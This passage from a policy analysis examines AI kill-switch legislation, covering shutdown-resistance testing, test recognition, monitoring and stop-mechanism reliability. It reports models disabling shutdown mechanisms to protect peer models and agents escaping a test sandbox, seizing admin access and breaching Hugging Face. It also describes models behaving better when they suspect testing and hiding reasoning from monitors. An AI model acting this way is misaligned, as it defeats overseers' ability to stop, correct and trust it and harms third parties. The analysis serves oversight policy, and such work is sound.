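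Models may also protect each other. Researchers at two University of California campuses gave seven models tasks whose completion would shut down another AI model, and all seven acted to preserve it, according to Fortune (2026). In 99.7% of trials, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism for a model with which it had a good working history, according to another Fortune article. A law that prohibited a system from resisting attempts "to stop it" would not cover this conduct. Dawn Song, one of the researchers, told the magazine that the prompts did not stress the importance of finishing the task, which distinguishes her results from those that Google DeepMind explained away.

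A narrow definition could say that a system complies if, once a verifiable stop order reaches it, it takes only the steps its operator has specified for reaching a safe state. A tester could apply this without guessing at the system's motives. But it would leave out threats, manipulation and the protection of other models, which are arguably more alarming.

### How much a clean test proves

Suppose a company runs 300 tests and its system accepts shutdown every time. The true rate of resistance could still be above zero. If the system resists with probability *p* on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no resistance in *n* runs is

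*(1 − p)ⁿ*

If none of *n* runs shows resistance to shutdown, the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate of resistance is roughly 3/*n*. So 300 clean runs support the claim that the rate is below 1%, but no stronger claim at that confidence level. Google DeepMind's 1,000 clean runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro put the rate below 0.3% for the environment and instructions tested. The 100 clean runs in BlueDot's project put it below 3%.

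A system that resists shutdown exactly 1% of the time would pass a 300-run test about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049). If a company submitted 20 slightly different versions, each with the same 1% rate, the chance that at least one would pass is about 63%. The law would have to make companies report every attempt, or a company could keep submitting versions until one passed.

Runs are rarely independent either. In Biyani and colleagues' sessions from real developers, four of the seven models complied with all 3,000 requests, so the simple formula puts their rates of noncompliance below 0.1%. But the requests came from only 50 sessions. If a model tends to behave the same way throughout a session, the test is closer to 50 trials and the upper bound is closer to 6%. The researchers allowed for this in their confidence intervals by resampling whole tasks.

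Compliance is much harder to measure if the system can recognise tests. If it resists shutdown 1% of the time in real use but recognises a fraction *r* of tests and always behaves well in those, its rate of resistance in testing falls to 1% × (1 − *r*).

| Share of tests the system recognises | Chance of passing 300 runs | Runs needed to cut that chance to 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 300 |
| 50% | 22% | 600 |
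| 90% | 74% | 3,000 |
| 99% | 97% | 30,000 |
| 100% | 100% | No number is enough |

A system that recognizes 90% of tests, and does not resist in those, gets the same test result as an honest system that resists once in 1,000 runs, but it is ten times as likely to resist in use. The regulator cannot tell the two apart by counting how often they resist, however many tests it runs.

### When the system recognises the test

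Evidence that models recognise tests has grown since 2025, mostly from the reasoning they write out before they act. In 33% of the runs in Google DeepMind's experiment in which Gemini 2.5 Pro did not comply at once, its reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. When the instructions had warned it about a shutdown, there were fewer such runs, but the share rose to 89%.

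Recent models often mention that they might be in a test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, includes tests by Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in AI systems. Astra's reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same setting, and in 50.6% at Astra's highest setting. Given these rates and the short time it had, Apollo believed that a low rate of misbehaviour was not substantial evidence about the model either way. Anthropic reported that its Claude Sonnet 5 voiced awareness of testing significantly more than earlier models.

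A model may recognize a test without saying so. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's finding that this model could often distinguish tests from real use even when its reasoning did not mention the difference.

Recognizing a test can also make a system behave worse. A model that takes a shutdown warning for a puzzle may resist because it thinks it is supposed to solve the puzzle, as Gemini's reasoning suggests it sometimes did. It might then fail the test but behave well in a real office. In simulated hacking exercises run by the UK's AI Security Institute, Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated and sometimes attacked targets outside the exercise. The institute could not yet say how far the suspicion explained the attacks. The percentages for voiced awareness can't simply replace *r* in the table above, because *r* covers only tests in which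 recognition makes the system behave better.

Testers can make tests harder to recognise. Biyani and colleagues asked two other AI models to estimate the probability that each transcript came from a test. Transcripts based on the two standard task sets scored about 0.95 and 0.98 after the shutdown exchange. Those based on real developers' sessions scored 0.79, slightly below the 0.81 that the same judges gave to a reference set of genuine transcripts. That is encouraging, but a system under test might be better than the judges at spotting clues. The shutdown request itself was a large clue, since the score before it was only 0.43.

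OpenAI took a similar approach by replaying 54,218 of its staff's past coding tasks with the new model, Astra. It voiced awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the replays, far less than in Apollo's tests but well above the 0.76% in the original traffic.

A regulator would have to infer whether a model recognises tests by comparing its behaviour in tests and in use. It could not search the model for this ability as it could search a diesel engine's software for a defeat device.

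### Monitoring, incident reports and liability

One way to avoid relying on tests is to watch what systems do in real use. This works better for shutdown resistance than for most misconduct, because a company knows when it issued a stop order and its own servers record whether the agent's computation or network traffic continued. Nobody has to interpret the model's reasoning. Every routine stop also counts as a trial, and since the stop is real, there is no test for the agent to recognise. If a company stopped agents 30,000 times in a month and all of them halted properly, it could put the rate of resistance to ordinary stops below 0.01%.

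The word "ordinary" limits the claim. Most agents that people stop are doing routine work, and little is lost by stopping them. A system might behave differently when much more depends on finishing. Logs also don't show whether an agent persuaded its operator not to stop it. Detecting that requires someone to read what the agent wrote, which is becoming less revealing. OpenAI now monitors all use of Astra that involves software tools, but it found that the model's reasoning contained less incriminating information than its predecessor's. Astra also sometimes evaded detection when researchers instructed it to. OpenAI still expects monitors to catch most highly destructive actions without seeing the reasoning.

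Incident reports would add cases from other companies, and the AI Kill Switch Act would require them within 15 days. They work best for resistance that somebody notices and the company is willing to admit. The regulator would also need each company's total number of stops to calculate a rate, since ten reports from a company that stops a million agents a month mean something different from ten reports from a company that stops a hundred. Requiring companies to report that total would take little effort.

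Liability after the event avoids the measurement problem because a court examines one incident and doesn't have to estimate a rate. It can also cover the threats and manipulation that a narrow ban leaves out, if they cause harm. However, no company can pay for a harm larger than its assets. A victim may also struggle to prove that the harm came from the agent's resistance and not from its original task, unless the law requires companies to keep records of stop orders and what followed.

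Supporters can also argue that a ban would help even if regulators enforced it badly. Engineers and auditors could cite a clear standard in arguments within the company, and a developer could no longer excuse an agent that ignored an order by saying it was only finishing its work. The ban would also apply in all conditions, whereas the diesel manufacturers could argue that their emissions limits applied only in the laboratory. These benefits are modest, and fines would give companies a reason not to look for resistance. A ban could require tests and exempt failures that the company finds, reports and fixes. A legislature would also need to avoid presenting a passed test as proof that a system will always stop.

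### Do developers know a reliable way to comply?

Developers have methods that work well under favourable conditions. Clear instructions eliminated resistance in Google DeepMind's runs, and when a signature check was available, GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable 5 and Grok 4.6 had resistance rates of at most 0.4% on all three sets of tasks. Training also seems to help. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around barriers such as access-denied messages in 64% of runs, and Astra did so in 19%. Access barriers differ from stop orders, but both kinds of test measure whether a model gives up a task when it should.

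Clearer rules also helped in the AI Security Institute's hacking exercises. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Those two attacks would still breach a ban that allowed no exceptions.

Some researchers think the remaining resistance will be hard to remove. According to Thorstad, the philosopher Elliott Thornley has proved that, under six assumptions, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if it keeps running will reliably act to prevent a shutdown. One assumption is that the agent cares only about outcomes, not about whether it interfered with the shutdown button. A developer might avoid this result by training an agent to object to interfering with the button, or to have no preference between running and stopping in the relevant cases. Thorstad argues that the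 technical solutions proposed so far make models perform considerably worse.

Developers' interests would partly conflict with the regulator's, because customers want agents that stop when told but also pay for agents that persist through obstacles. OpenAI attributes most of the misconduct it finds in coding work to agents being too eager to finish and interpreting their permissions too broadly.

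Whether a ban is feasible depends on how it is written. Several 2026 models already appear to meet a 1% limit on resistance to signed shutdown requests in software work. An absolute ban across all uses would require a guarantee that no developer knows how to give and no regulator knows how to check. Biyani and colleagues tested only programming tasks, using goals they supplied, and even there a model's agreement to stop did not establish that the process had ended.

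## What would a required stop mechanism have to do, and what would it miss?

A stop-mechanism mandate is better than a resistance ban by most criteria a legislator would use. A regulator can test whether a control works by using it. Engineers know how to cut off a hosted model, and the method varies little between data centres. Companies want to be able to stop their own agents, though they are less keen on drills that interrupt paying customers. A company could game the drills by halting idle agents at quiet times, but the regulator can prevent this by choosing the time and the agents.

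A required stop mechanism is less effective when copies of the model run on other people's computers, when the system can interfere with the mechanism, or when nobody decides to use it. Two events in the summer of 2026 tested companies' ability to stop their models.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model finds and exploits software weaknesses. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see what the models could do, but meant to keep the agents off the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents got online anyway and looked for answers to the test. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release drove most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

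OpenAI published a separate technical report, which gives the dates on which staff could have stopped the agents and did stop them:

| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff trace it to the test and advise that they need not stop the run. |
| July 5–7 | Staff find that agents have taken over an internal software store. They take it offline, rebuild it and resume the tests. |
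| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face. |
| July 19–20 | A new alert leads OpenAI to stop the test, block it from running again and connect it to Hugging Face. |
| July 23 | Staff report that they have shut down all work involving this family of models. |
| July 25 | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model and models derived from it. |
| July 29 | OpenAI shuts down one more version from the same family, which it had missed. |

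Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) led with the missed chance to stop the run on June 27. The staff on call already knew that the agents were using the software store to exchange messages and move through the network. Stopping the run then would probably have prevented the break-in two weeks later, unless agents in another run had found the same route.

Until July 19, OpenAI could have stopped the test but didn't. After that, it wanted to stop the models but needed ten days to find every version. A mandate to maintain a stop mechanism mainly addresses the second problem.

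### What a workable rule would fix

The AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, leaves most of the detail to the cybersecurity agency CISA. The table compares the bill as introduced in the U.S. House with a fuller rule for hosted agents. The time limits in the last column are examples.

| Question | H.R. 9917 | A fuller rule |
|---|---|---|
| What does the company stop? | The model's output, users' access, particular accounts, or the whole system | Also training runs and internal copies, using a current list of every running version |
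| Who may order it? | The company, or the Secretary of Homeland Security after a covered incident | Any trained person on duty may stop a system; only a senior person outside the project may restart it |
| How fast? | "As soon as practicable" after an emergency order | One agent within 30 seconds; every copy of a model within an hour |
| What state follows? | The company preserves the model and its records and warns users | Also: no half-finished work, no live passwords or accounts left behind |
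| How often does the company drill? | Not specified | Weekly for single agents, twice a year for a whole service, and after major software changes |
| Who checks? | Officials, after the company confirms that it has carried out an order | An independent tester who chooses the time and the agents |

The rule should make stopping easier than restarting. OpenAI resumed its tests two days after the July 5 alert, and by July 8 the agents had regained internet access and rebuilt their message board. The people who approved the restart had fixed the weakness they knew about, but the leaders handling the response didn't yet understand why the board mattered.

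OpenAI has since made stopping the default for its most severe alerts. It expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On June 27, the run continued because staff saw no need to stop it. A regulator could require every company to make stopping the default, which would do more to prevent a failure like the one on June 27 than any requirement for a better switch.

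Even 30 minutes may be too long. On July 11, agents posted Hugging Face credentials to their shared board 26 minutes after first extracting them. OpenAI also allows up to 30 minutes for sending the alert, so a stop could take an hour. OpenAI is working on ending a test automatically if nobody answers, and eventually aims to make shutdown fully automatic for severe problems.

The safe state also has to include what the agents leave behind, which can cause trouble even when they are no longer running. On July 19, agents running on a different model found key material left over from the earlier activity and used it to regain administrator access. The next day, OpenAI's staff removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created and disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages.

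Under H.R. 9917, the official check comes after a company has carried out an emergency order. The Secretary may also investigate at other times, but the bill sets no schedule of inspections. An inspector who asked a company to find and halt every copy of a model before an emergency would learn whether the company's list of copies was complete. If OpenAI had been under an emergency order in July and had confirmed completion on the 23rd, the confirmation would have been wrong.

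### How reliable is reliable enough?

In the field of functional safety, engineers set reliability targets for equipment that has to work when something goes wrong. The field's main international standard, IEC 61508, covers electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems. For a safety function needed no more than about once a year, the standard uses the average *probability of failure on demand*, the chance that the function doesn't work when needed. It defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), each ten times stricter than the one before.

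The table gives the upper limit for each level and the number of drills without a failure that would support it at 95% confidence, using the 3/*n* bound that applies to clean tests of resistance.

| Level | Chance of failure when needed | Clean drills needed | Time at one drill a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | Below 1 in 10 | 30 | 7 months |
| SIL 2 | Below 1 in 100 | 300 | 6 years |
| SIL 3 | Below 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 58 years |
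| SIL 4 | Below 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 577 years |

A mandate could require a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, shown by 3,000 consecutive drills without a failure. This is practical for stopping a single agent, because a large company stops agents all the time and could do 3,000 drills in a day. It is not practical for withdrawing a whole service, because a company that held two full drills a year for ten years without a failure could claim only that the failure rate was below about 14%.

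A drill that stops 3,000 agents with one command is closer to one test of the command system than to 3,000 separate tests, because every stop depends on that system.

For rare events, engineers usually calculate reliability from the parts. Suppose a control develops a hidden fault λ times a year on average, and staff test it every *T* years and repair any fault they find. A fault appears on average halfway between two tests, so the control is broken for about half an interval each time. As long as λ*T* is small, the average probability of failure on demand is roughly

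*PFD ≈ λ × T / 2*

If a cut-off develops a hidden fault once in ten years on average (λ = 0.1 per year) and is tested yearly, it has about a 5% chance of failing when needed. Monthly tests reduce that to about 0.4%, and weekly tests to just under 0.1%, which reaches SIL 3. A regulator could use this calculation to choose a drill schedule, but it assumes that the test finds every fault, and the shear-ram tests before the Deepwater Horizon disaster did not.

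Software fits the calculation less well than valves and relays do. IEC 61508 applies the probability targets to random hardware failures, such as a worn-out relay. A software fault is systematic, meaning it appears every time the same conditions arise, so the standard controls software mainly through requirements on how engineers develop and test it. A stop command that fails only when an agent has started work on another company's servers will succeed in all 3,000 drills if none of them includes such an agent.

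The control is also only part of the response. Suppose monitoring misses 5% of emergencies, staff wrongly decide not to stop in 10% of the rest, and the control fails once in 1,000 attempts. The whole response then fails about 14.6% of the time, and making the control ten times as reliable would lower that to 14.5%. A regulator who measured only the control would certify it to SIL 3, although the whole response would not meet SIL 1. Some drills should therefore start with an alert and let staff decide what to do.

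### When the agent can affect the control

All these figures assume that the control fails independently of what the agent does. This is reasonable for a pump, which can't look for its own off switch. But an agent with enough access to its surroundings might change the control, copy itself elsewhere or lock out the staff, whether it intended to avoid a stop or was only pursuing its task.

Let *f* be the failure rate in drills, *a* the share of real emergencies in which the agent's conduct affects the control, and *g* the failure rate in those emergencies. The overall failure rate is

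*(1 − a) × f + a × g*

With *f* at 1 in 1,000, *a* at 10% and *g* at 50%, the result is about 5.1%, or 51 times the rate in the drills. More ordinary drills would make the regulator more certain about *f* but provide no information about *a* or *g*. *a* is probably higher in emergencies than on ordinary days, because people urgently want to stop an agent that has already got past other controls.

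The July incident makes the concern realistic. By July 19, agents had full administrator access to a cluster of OpenAI's research computers that supported the virtual machines running its agents' work. Anyone with that access can usually restart programs and change who else may log in. OpenAI's account describes agents trying to get test answers, not to stay running, and the company did stop them. But stopping them depended partly on the agents not using their access to prevent it.

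A mandate can deal with part of this by requiring a cut-off that staff could use even if an intruder controlled everything else, such as, at the extreme, cutting power at the building. The regulator can then test *g* directly by giving a team of security experts, or another AI system, the same access as the agent and asking it to defeat the control. OpenAI similarly concluded that each security objective needs several overlapping controls that are independent of one another.

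Such tests can find weaknesses, but they can't reliably estimate *g*, because a more capable model may find a route the testers missed. A claimed failure rate should therefore lapse when the company deploys a much more capable model, even if the switch is unchanged. Under IEC 61508, designers should also analyse security threats where they can foresee deliberate interference.

### Would H.R. 9917 have applied to OpenAI?

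The bill's sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in. The announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), claims that the bill addresses the problems behind the break-in, but the bill's definitions make this doubtful.

The research model probably cost enough to count as "covered technology", since the threshold is $100 million of computing and OpenAI describes the model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. But a company is covered only if it also offers "such technology" to third parties and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Nobody outside OpenAI could use the research model, and it had earned nothing. OpenAI would be covered for that model only if CISA or a court treated all the company's models as one technology.

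Another difficulty is that the list of covered incidents excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began inside such a test. The government could argue that the test ended at the edge of OpenAI's network, so the attack on Hugging Face's live systems was outside it. The bill gives this argument some support by defining red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. OpenAI could reply that "other structured testing" has no such condition.

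Without the exclusion, the conduct would fit the definition of a loss-of-control scenario quite well. The definition covers a system that pursues a goal its developer didn't intend, including by changing safety restrictions without permission. OpenAI called the incident evidence that agents can take "dangerous actions that no human directed". Agents had also begun leaving one another messages during training in May. Training may not count as testing, so the bill could arguably cover some of that milder conduct and still miss the July attack.

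The exclusion has a good reason, since a duty to report every bad test result would discourage testing. A narrower exclusion would cover only tests whose effects stay inside the controlled environment. The duty to maintain a stop mechanism could also extend to any model above the computing threshold, whether or not the company sells it.

H.R. 9917 would regulate public products but might leave out internal tests, which can have weaker safeguards. OpenAI had not applied its production safeguards to this evaluation. It later found that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure in the same test could fall by a factor of more than 100 with the software and instructions it uses for ChatGPT.

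Even full coverage would have come too late to prevent the attack. A company has 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. If that period had started with the alert on June 27, the report would have been due on July 12, the day after agents first broke into Hugging Face's systems. A required inventory and drill might have shortened the search for copies after July 20.

### Withdrawing Claude Fable 5

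The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 a month earlier was a simpler case. Anthropic released both models on June 9. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on June 12. Anthropic announced the same day that it was removing both models. It said Fable 5 was deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Its other models stayed available.

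Anthropic couldn't identify the foreign users the order covered, so everyone lost access. This would have satisfied a mandate that required only a complete shutdown, but most of the disruption came from the lack of a more precise option. H.R. 9917 would require the ability to suspend particular accounts, which helps only if the company can tell whose accounts they are.

The dates in Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) show that restoring access took much longer than removing it. The government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's services on July 1, 19 days after the order, but had yet to return to the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A stop rule therefore needs a procedure for ending the stop that specifies who decides and what evidence they need.

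The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic said the government's letter gave no specific details of the concern. In Anthropic's own tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could reproduce the exploit. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but it named the models, so other researchers could check.

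Lieu's office also cites this episode, saying that the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law". H.R. 9917 would offer a clearer process, with a required finding, a way to request reconsideration, and court review. But it probably would not have authorized the order, because a way around a model's safeguards, found by researchers, is not sabotage of a shutdown, concealment by the model, mass harm or a loss-of-control scenario. The Commerce Department could still use its export powers in the same way.

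The revenue test might also have excluded Fable 5. The model went on sale in June 2026, so it earned nothing in 2025. If the law counted each model's revenue separately, no model would be covered in the calendar year of its release, when people know least about it. CISA could avoid this by counting the revenue of a company's whole family of models together, since the bill requires it to update the definitions.

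Anthropic did not object to a shutdown power as such. It argued that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear and based on technical facts.

### Models that nobody can recall

Both companies could stop their models because they controlled the computers that ran them and the files that contained them. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" its research model. A developer that has published its model's weights can close its own hosted service and delete its own files, but it can't do the same to copies that other people have downloaded. Those copies will keep working without any connection to the developer.

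Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point told ITPro that AI already runs on phones, laptops and private networks, and that "you'd have to find all of it before you could shut it down". Car recalls face a similar problem, but cars have registered owners and can't be copied in a few minutes.

H.R. 9917 barely addresses released weights. It lists how a developer makes its weights available as one factor for CISA to consider when updating the definitions of covered companies and systems. The bill requires a covered company to be able to stop "a covered technology of such covered entity". If this means only the copies the company runs, a developer could publish its weights and still comply. If it means every copy, no developer of a published model could comply, so the bill would in effect ban covered companies from publishing large models. A legislature ought to make that choice explicitly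 instead of leaving it to interpretation.

A mandate can still reach large hosting companies. A cloud provider that earned enough from running somebody else's published model might count as a covered company and have to be able to stop its own copies. Stopping them would cut off many ordinary users, but not a determined group with its own hardware. The last dependable point to stop such a model is before publication, so any protection has to come from testing it and deciding whether to publish it.

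This limit will matter more as published models improve. OpenAI expects that many outside models, including open-source ones, will soon have capabilities comparable to those of its July agents.

### Objections to kill-switch bills

The most common legal objection concerns the trigger. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier and Klaassen, 2026) argues that it remains "dangerously unclear" who would use a kill switch, what it would turn off and when that would be justified. H.R. 9917 answers some of this. The company carries out the stop, and the Secretary can order one only after an incident listed in the bill. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported that CISA's rules would also decide which incidents count, but the bill lets CISA redefine only which companies and technology are covered.

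The bill's definition of a loss-of-control scenario includes an AI system behaving contrary to instructions in a "high-stakes context". The bill doesn't define that term, so a hospital scheduling agent that ignored an instruction might qualify. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation praised the bill for letting the government act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk", but the emergency power is narrower and requires an incident that has already happened.

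Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited regulation, calls a mandated kill switch over any information technology "extraordinarily dangerous" if a government abuses it (*'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, Reason, 2026). According to the article, a 2010 proposal for an internet kill switch failed partly because of concerns about free speech. The bill has some protections, including judicial review and a report to Congress after each order. However, it also requires companies to be able to suspend accounts that the Secretary identifies as likely to break a service's terms, a requirement that has little to do with preventing catastrophe. Removing that clause would weaken Thierer's objection and leave the emergency stop intact.

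Disruption is a more practical concern. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told ITPro that work that depends on a model could stop overnight. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security said smaller companies are more exposed because they tend to depend on the same few models. The sponsors reply that the response would be graduated, from slowing a system to stopping it completely. But the bill only asks the Secretary to consider such steps, along with the risk to critical infrastructure and the option of moving dependent services to a backup or an earlier model. The Fable 5 suspension suggests that a fallback should be compulsory at least for hospitals, utilities and similar users.

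A survey of 459 security and compliance staff by the software company Kiteworks found that 79% of organisations had no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time. Kiteworks sells security products, so it benefits from alarming results, but the figure suggests that a mandate on developers alone would leave many of the customers closest to an agent unable to stop it. Some companies already ask their AI suppliers for such controls in contracts, according to Monique Bhargava, a lawyer at Reed Smith quoted in TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*.

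Bhargava expects opposition because the controls are costly to build and some existing technology lacks them. She also notes that technology changes much faster than legislation. The pace of change would be a strong objection to a law that specified a device, but H.R. 9917 requires only a capability, and CISA would renew its rule every year. CISA's voluntary standards are more likely to go out of date while companies still follow them.

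Thierer makes a related argument that everyone will aim for the legal minimum, producing "a sort of false baseline of safety". Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which supports the bill, replies that "brakes are the reason cars go fast", by which he means that customers will trust and buy systems that their makers can stop. Thierer and Beall can both be right about different companies. A published failure rate, with a named level for each service, would give companies something to compete on above the minimum.

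Thierer also objects that American law doesn't govern Chinese systems, and that the bill could put American developers at a disadvantage. He is right about models that run entirely abroad. But the bill doesn't exempt foreign companies, so it could cover a foreign company that sold a hosted model widely enough, although officials would find the company hard to inspect. The revenue threshold limits that disadvantage, since any company that meets it already earns at least $500 million a year from the system.

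A company could also satisfy the law with a control that nobody ever uses. The sponsors answer that the Secretary could order a stop. But in June it was OpenAI's own staff who knew about the agents, and the government can't order a halt to something it hasn't heard of. Thierer thinks it very unlikely that officials could use the bill quickly enough against a cyber intrusion. A mandate would handle this better if it required staff to stop first when unsure and protected them from punishment for false alarms.
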